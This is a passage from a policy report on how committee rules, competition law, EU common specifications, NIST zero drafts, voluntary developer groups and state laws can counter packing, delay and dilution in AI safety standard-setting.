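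The IETF has also refused to adopt a formal balance rule, arguing that its openness achieves much the same result. Baron and colleagues consider this approach effective, though one of them has been the IETF's legal counsel. Openness did not produce an even mix, since most participants came from the private sector by 2001. The IETF does limit influence over its leadership by choosing the ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers. No more than two can have the same affiliation, however many volunteers a company enters.

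### Reserving votes for national bodies

The EU has restricted who can vote on the standards it requests. CEN and CENELEC have national members, but companies can join the telecommunications body ETSI directly and vote there. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023), of the trade-policy think tank ECIPE, say that the EU's 2022 standards strategy was based mainly on a belief that decision-making at the three bodies favoured non-EU multinationals.

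Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), only representatives of national standards bodies may take three kinds of decision on standards the Commission has requested:

- whether to accept or refuse the request
- whether to start the new projects it needs
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

A company at ETSI can help write a standard that the Commission has requested but can't vote on whether to adopt it. The rule that bars this vote has applied since 9 July 2023, and the Commission may send requests only to bodies that follow it.

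The amendment blocks corporate votes at the final stage, but a company can still shape the text earlier in a working group or influence a national body from within. It probably made little difference to corporate power on JTC 21, because national bodies already voted there and industry held most of the seats on several of those bodies' AI committees.

One drawback is that national bodies outside the European Economic Area, such as Britain's, are excluded from the three decisions, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480* (2023). Bauer and colleagues object more broadly that in seeking more control the EU "risks killing the goose that lays the golden egg". Companies might contribute less expertise if they have less say in the result. The concern is reasonable, but ECIPE generally favours open trade, and the amendment still lets companies take part in drafting.

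### Competition law as a last resort

When a committee's own rules fail, someone who has lost business can sometimes go to court. The plastic-conduit maker sued Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, which had recruited 155 of the 230 voters. A jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had "subverted" the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million, which US competition law triples to $11.4 million.

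Allied argued that it was immune because governments adopt the code as law, so packing the meeting was a form of lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in 1988. It reasoned that NFPA was a private association whose members included competitors, and that following its rules to the letter did not make Allied's conduct acceptable. Standards benefit competition only if safeguards stop members with a financial interest from biasing the process.

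The judgment largely avoids the problem of proving motive, because the jury objected to how Allied won the vote, whatever the company believed. Allied's safety concern was not a mere pretext, since there was some scientific evidence that plastic conduit could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. Allied could have made that case at the meeting.

The Court's earlier decision in *Hydrolevel* concerned the standards body itself. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a rival device with a time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the relevant subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote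 the reply, and ASME sent it on its own stationery in April 1971. The reply implied that devices with a time delay were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it against Hydrolevel.

ASME later investigated and cleared its officials, but it did not discover that James had helped write the question. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because the two men had appeared to act with its authority, even if they meant to benefit only themselves or their employers. The Court thought that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse, and that excusing it for not knowing about the abuse would encourage it not to look.

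Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies in 2004. Baron and colleagues explain that a qualifying body no longer faces triple damages and can have a court weigh the benefits of its work against the harm to competition. To qualify, it needs procedures that ensure openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The law gives standards bodies a reason to adopt these procedures, but it sets no quota for balance.

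Court cases are slow. Eight years passed between the NFPA vote and the Supreme Court's judgment, and by then the code allowed plastic conduit in every building. Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit before the trial began.

The two cases would also be of limited use against an AI spoiler. Both claimants were competitors that had lost sales. If the large AI developers together weakened a safety test, they might all benefit, and the people at risk from the models would probably struggle to show the same kind of loss. A company that objects at length on its own has not conspired with anyone. *Allied Tube* also left lobbying of governments protected, so a company could still ask a legislature for the weaker rule. Competition law can also discourage strict joint commitments, as it did when US politicians threatened the banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

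### Packing, delay and dilution

The rules differ most in how well they deal with packing and delay.

| Rule | Effect on packing | Effect on delay | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Exposes it | Almost none | Consultants with confidential clients |
| One vote per organisation | Strong, except against alliances | None | Engineers who disagree with their employers |
| Attendance | Stops last-minute recruits | Helps only with absentees | Groups with little money for travel |
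| Limits on one interest | Moderate | Weak if the permitted share can block | Bodies that must recruit missing groups |
| Reasons and proposed text | Weak | Exposes shifting objections | Objectors with little time |
| Appeals | Work if someone broke a rule | Can add to it | Members without legal help |
| Rough consensus | Strong with a good chair | Ends repetition | The chair |
| National-body votes | Strong against company votes only | None | Bodies outside the core group |
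| Competition law | Strong but years late | Very weak | Whoever has to sue |

Packing is the easier problem because the recruited members can be counted. Disclosure, an attendance requirement and one vote per organisation (entity voting) would together make most of the recruiting described here pointless. For a safety committee, disclosure and attendance are probably the better starting point, because they leave engineers free to vote against their employers. The committee can reserve entity voting for groups where dominance has already appeared, as the IEEE did.

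Delay is harder to limit, because the same right to object protects both the person stalling and the engineer who has found a fault. Rough consensus comes closest to telling the two apart, because the group considers what the objection is and whether anyone has answered it. None of the rules does much to stop a single well-prepared expert who attends every meeting, declares an employer, gives reasons and dilutes the text by persuading a tired working group to add "where feasible".

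## What can be done when a group stalls or its terms are diluted?

A committee can stall or agree on a weak text without anyone breaking its rules. Governments and the more ambitious members then have to look for remedies outside those rules.

### Making deadlock costly

A member deciding whether to stall compares the committee's standard with what will happen without one. In the earlier example, nothing would happen, so a company saved $2 million for every month of delay. Suppose the government now announces that it will impose its own rule if the committee hasn't finished in a year. Accepting the committee's standard today would cost the company $144 million over the next six years. If the company stalls, it pays nothing for the first year and then, if the government keeps its word, follows the government's rule for the other five.

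If that rule costs $3 million a month, stalling will cost the company $180 million, which is more than giving in would cost. Stalling costs nothing if the government does nothing, so the company will give in only if it thinks the government is at least 80% likely to act. A rule that costs no more than the committee's standard wouldn't deter the company even if the rule were certain to come, because stalling would still save the company a year of compliance costs.

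The threat backfires if a member prefers the fallback. A company that needs some standard to sell its product would normally compromise in the end, but a mild fallback gives it a reason to let the committee fail. If the EU promised to adopt the ISO text whenever JTC 21 was late, companies that preferred the ISO text would have a reason to delay JTC 21. A consumer group that wants strict rules would also gain from deadlock if it expected a tougher text from officials than from the committee.

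The mildest fallback is to postpone legal duties until the standard is ready, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties. For late cybersecurity standards, the Commission instead drafted a two-month extension for the standards bodies in July 2026 and left the dates of companies' legal duties unchanged, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer that stalls those standards only shortens its own time to prepare, but it also shortens the time for every honest manufacturer.

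### Common specifications under the AI Act

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications, technical rules that can take the place of a missing harmonised standard. Two online versions of the provision, at ai-act-law.eu and in Algolia's *Article 41*, set out the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and at least one of the following must be true:

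- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards do too little to address concerns about fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Official Journal cites no standard for the requirement and is unlikely to cite one "within a reasonable period". The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution".

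Before drafting, the Commission must inform the committee overseeing EU standardisation that the conditions are met. It also consults the Act's advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. The European Commission's *Article 41* page explains that systems following the specifications gain a presumption of conformity. A provider that chooses another method must justify it. If suitable harmonised standards arrive later, the Commission repeals the specifications.

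JTC 21's missed deadlines seem to satisfy the second condition on the list. The "reasonable period" is a bigger obstacle, because CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. A committee that always seems to be a few months from finishing could keep the Commission waiting for a long time. Article 41 also mentions the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission must request standards for those duties before it can apply the article to them.

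The threat has not been very credible so far. Article 41 was due to take effect only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 41*), a year after JTC 21 missed its extended deadline. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers much the same. The Commission appears not to have adopted common specifications for AI since, although it adopted them for certain high-risk medical tests in 2022.

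The Commission promised to reconsider if it receives finished standards and finds them inadequate. Diluting a standard is therefore more likely than delaying it to lead the Commission to write a replacement.

### Should the Commission write the contested standards?

Karen Yeung, a professor of law and ethics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the European Commission to take charge of some standards from the start. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their two-track proposal. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would stay responsible for standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would preside over common specifications where a provider's interests conflict with those of other people, or where protecting those people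 is politically contentious.

Engineers can measure how much more often hiring software rejects older applicants than younger ones, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can settle such questions to suit themselves in a standards committee, and that the public should be able to take part in deciding them through an open process.

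They accept that someone still has to work out the procedures and the criteria for choosing a track. That could be difficult because many AI standards would fit both tracks. A risk-management standard, for example, protects both health and fundamental rights. A company that expected a less strict standard from CEN would argue that the subject was technical.

There are also three practical objections to common specifications, one of which concerns expertise. Commission officials have reviewed JTC 21's drafts, but writing a reliable test for bias is harder than finding faults in someone else's. The Commission could appoint outside experts, as it did for the code of practice on general-purpose AI, though many of the people who know most about these systems work for the companies that sell them.

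Common specifications also raise concerns about legitimacy. Before the Commission requests a harmonised standard, it consults interested groups and needs approval from member states. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), says it is unclear whether similar safeguards would apply to preparing common specifications. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, is also critical of them, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

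This criticism would be stronger if JTC 21 were more open about its own members. The code of practice is a better reason for caution. The Commission ran that process, yet model providers had more access to the drafters than most participants did. Putting the Commission in charge changes whom companies need to persuade but may not reduce their influence.

The third objection is that a separate European text could lead to trade disputes and make companies run two sets of tests. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, but allow exceptions when a standard is unsuitable for a legitimate aim. The EU could reasonably argue for an exception, since the Commission has already found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act use "risk" in different senses.

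Copyright makes it harder to reuse international texts. After the Court of Justice's March 2024 ruling on public access to harmonised standards, ISO and the IEC sued the Commission. In its brief, Kommerskollegium said that nobody had supplied a harmonised standard based on an ISO or IEC text for citation since March 2024. Common specifications would have to leave out such texts or risk a legal dispute by reproducing them.

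### The Commission's proposal of October 2026

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the 2012 rules have struggled with fast-moving technologies, particularly software. EUbusiness reports that the Commission estimates its proposals would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. JTC 21 was not especially slow by the six-year average, as only 41 months had passed since the first request. This is one more reason not to treat its lateness as evidence of obstruction.

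Several of the proposals would affect a member who wants to stall or dilute a standard.

| Proposal | How it could help | How a member could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines | Shows earlier that a project is in trouble | Stall until officials accept a weaker text |
| Common specifications as a targeted fallback | Makes deadlock less useful | Stall if the fallback looks milder |
| Interim outputs that support conformity | Companies can start before the full standard is ready | Get weak wording into the interim text, then delay its replacement |
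| Work by other standards organisations | Gives the Commission an alternative to a stalled committee | Push for the organisation where it has most influence |
| Published lists of participants | Lets outsiders see who took part | Take part through a consultant whose client stays hidden |

Clearer deadlines will achieve little on their own. JTC 21 already had deadlines, and when it missed them, the EU gave companies more time. Publishing interim texts is more promising, because a company gains less from delaying the last chapter of a standard if the earlier ones are already in use. But the Commission would have to review an interim text as carefully as a final one, or give it an expiry date.

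Opening the system to other organisations would help most where the best experts already work elsewhere. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation, points out that much of the important work on software standards takes place outside the three recognised European bodies. Opening the system could also encourage the forum shopping that Roberts and Ziosi warned about, unless the Commission chooses the organisation before companies begin lobbying for one.

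ΕΕΛΛΑΚ says that the standards organisations would have to publish a list of participants for every standard. Outsiders could then count the business members of JTC 21 directly, which would address part of the dispute over the committee. If the lists omitted consultants' clients, some of the dispute would remain unsettled.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but say that parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system, according to *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), a summary on the Italian news site Zazoom. The proposal would take away some of their exclusive role. Adach welcomes the reform on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and expects open-source communities to benefit. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it could not rescue the current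 AI standards even if it worked well.

### Starting from a complete draft

In a pilot it announced in March 2025, NIST is trying to save committees time by giving them a complete first text, or "zero draft". NIST asks the public to suggest topics, picks one, publishes an outline, turns it into a draft and revises that in response to comments. It then plans to submit the revised draft to a private-sector standards body as a proposal for a new project.

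When a committee starts with a blank page, a member can keep a clause out by withholding agreement, but if it starts with a complete draft that includes the clause, that member usually has to persuade the others to remove it. Anyone can also compare the final standard with the zero draft, and NIST publishes the comments it receives. JTC 21 doesn't give outsiders comparable access.

However, the standards body can still change anything, and its members keep their votes. Weak wording in a zero draft would also have the same advantage as strong wording. Large AI developers can contribute through the NIST AI Consortium, which Dunietz's NIST presentation, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, lists among the sources of input.

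The pilot covers two topics: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. NIST published an outline on documentation in September 2025, with comments due by 17 October for use in the first draft (NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, 2025). The draft followed in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). At the end of July, the draft on testing and evaluation was still an outline, and NIST had not reported submitting either one to a standards body.

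Producing one public draft had therefore taken 16 months, and no formal committee had yet started work. Whether the process saves time overall is still an open question, as Dunietz says. The content is also fairly cautious. The documentation draft lists information that developers "should or could" publish, which makes these recommendations rather than requirements. The testing draft will give a general framework without focusing on particular methods, so a committee would still have to settle the details that companies are most likely to fight over.

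### Starting with the most willing

Members who want a strict agreement can also begin without the others. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a group that admits states gradually, starting with the most willing, can reach deeper cooperation than one that invites every state at the start. The founders set demanding terms, which later members have to accept, and a supermajority rule makes it hard for newcomers to weaken them. This avoids much of the trade-off between deep cooperation and wide participation.

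In the earlier voting example, seven companies with limits of 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 adopted level 6 under a two-thirds rule. If only the three companies with the highest limits start the group, they can adopt level 8. Suppose customers then begin to favour members, which makes every outsider willing to accept a standard two levels stricter. The companies with limits of 7 and 6 would now join at level 8. Weakening the standard would take four of the five votes, so the two newcomers couldn't do it alone.

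One objection is that the two companies still outside may be the most dangerous. We can compare the groups by giving each company one point of risk for every step its rule falls below 10, and 10 points if it follows no rule.

| Group | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Five members at level 8, two companies outside | 30 |
| Seven members at level 6, all complying | 28 |
| Seven members at level 6, two ignoring the rule | 40 |

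The inclusive group is slightly better than the small one if its reluctant members obey a rule they voted against, and much worse if they don't. They probably won't in a voluntary group, which favours starting small. But if one of the companies outside the small group is a leading developer that poses three times as much risk as any other company, the small group's total rises to 50, compared with only 36 for the inclusive group if everyone complies. Getting that developer to accept even modest terms would therefore make a large difference.

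Starting with a small group works best when outsiders want something the members can provide, such as access to customers. For example, countries that want to join the European Union's market as full members must adopt its existing laws. Even so, a new member can later block decisions that require unanimity. A small group of AI developers has less to offer. Its members could also loosen their own rules in response to a careless rival outside the group, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to do.

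### Entry, checking and expulsion

A voluntary group can require companies to show that they meet its terms before they join. By contrast, companies that signed the Seoul commitments got good publicity months before they had to publish their safety frameworks. If organisers listed a company only after it had published a framework that outside reviewers found complete, a company with no plan to comply would have less reason to sign. Smaller developers might need help paying for the review.

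Outside checks should continue after a company joins, because its practices can change and, as the Responsible Care example showed, a group that doesn't check its members can attract poor performers. An AI group could ask independent evaluators to confirm that each member has run the tests its framework requires. The evaluators would need enough access to do this, and no member should be able to veto findings about itself.

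Expulsion works only if a member loses something by leaving. In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil suspended the certification of IOI, a large Malaysian producer, after complaints about forest clearing in Indonesia. Unilever, Mars and Kellogg moved to stop buying from IOI. The company sued but soon dropped the case, and it regained its certification about four months after the suspension. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which asks countries to disclose income from oil, gas and mining, had less leverage over Azerbaijan. When it suspended the country in 2017 over restrictions on civil society, the government withdrew from the initiative the next day.

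An AI group would often be closer to the second position, at least until large customers or governments made membership a condition of buying a model. If the group expelled a leading developer, the other members could also lose that developer's warnings about incidents. A group could begin with smaller penalties, such as publicly naming the promise a member has failed to keep or suspending that member's vote on new terms.

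A majority could use the power to expel against an honest critic, so it is safer to expel members for failing duties that outsiders can verify, such as publishing a report or admitting an evaluator, than for being "obstructive". An AI group of competitors would also need fair procedures to reduce the risk of a competition lawsuit.

### Turning promises into law

A legislature can make a voluntary commitment binding, so that companies can no longer withdraw from it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, did this with a central promise of the Seoul commitments. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

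The law made it harder to weaken a framework quietly. A company could still change its framework but had to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also applied to companies that had never made a voluntary promise. But each company still chose its own risk thresholds, and a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one.

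The 2025 law was also milder than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the 2025 law did neither. Companies had promised at the Seoul summit not to deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its most severe risks, but the California law made that promise binding only on companies that put it in their own frameworks.

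New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

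The EU went further by making some safety measures compulsory. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. Providers that refused to sign the code of practice, such as Meta, still have these duties. But the public may learn less than under California's law, because companies that follow the code send their full frameworks to the Commission and need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to manage the risk.

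Companies can lobby against a bill as hard as they can against a draft standard, and the American bills lost some of their strongest provisions. But legislatures publish each version of a bill. Anyone can see that New York's bill prohibited risky releases in June 2025 and that the amended law does not, and can ask the governor why.
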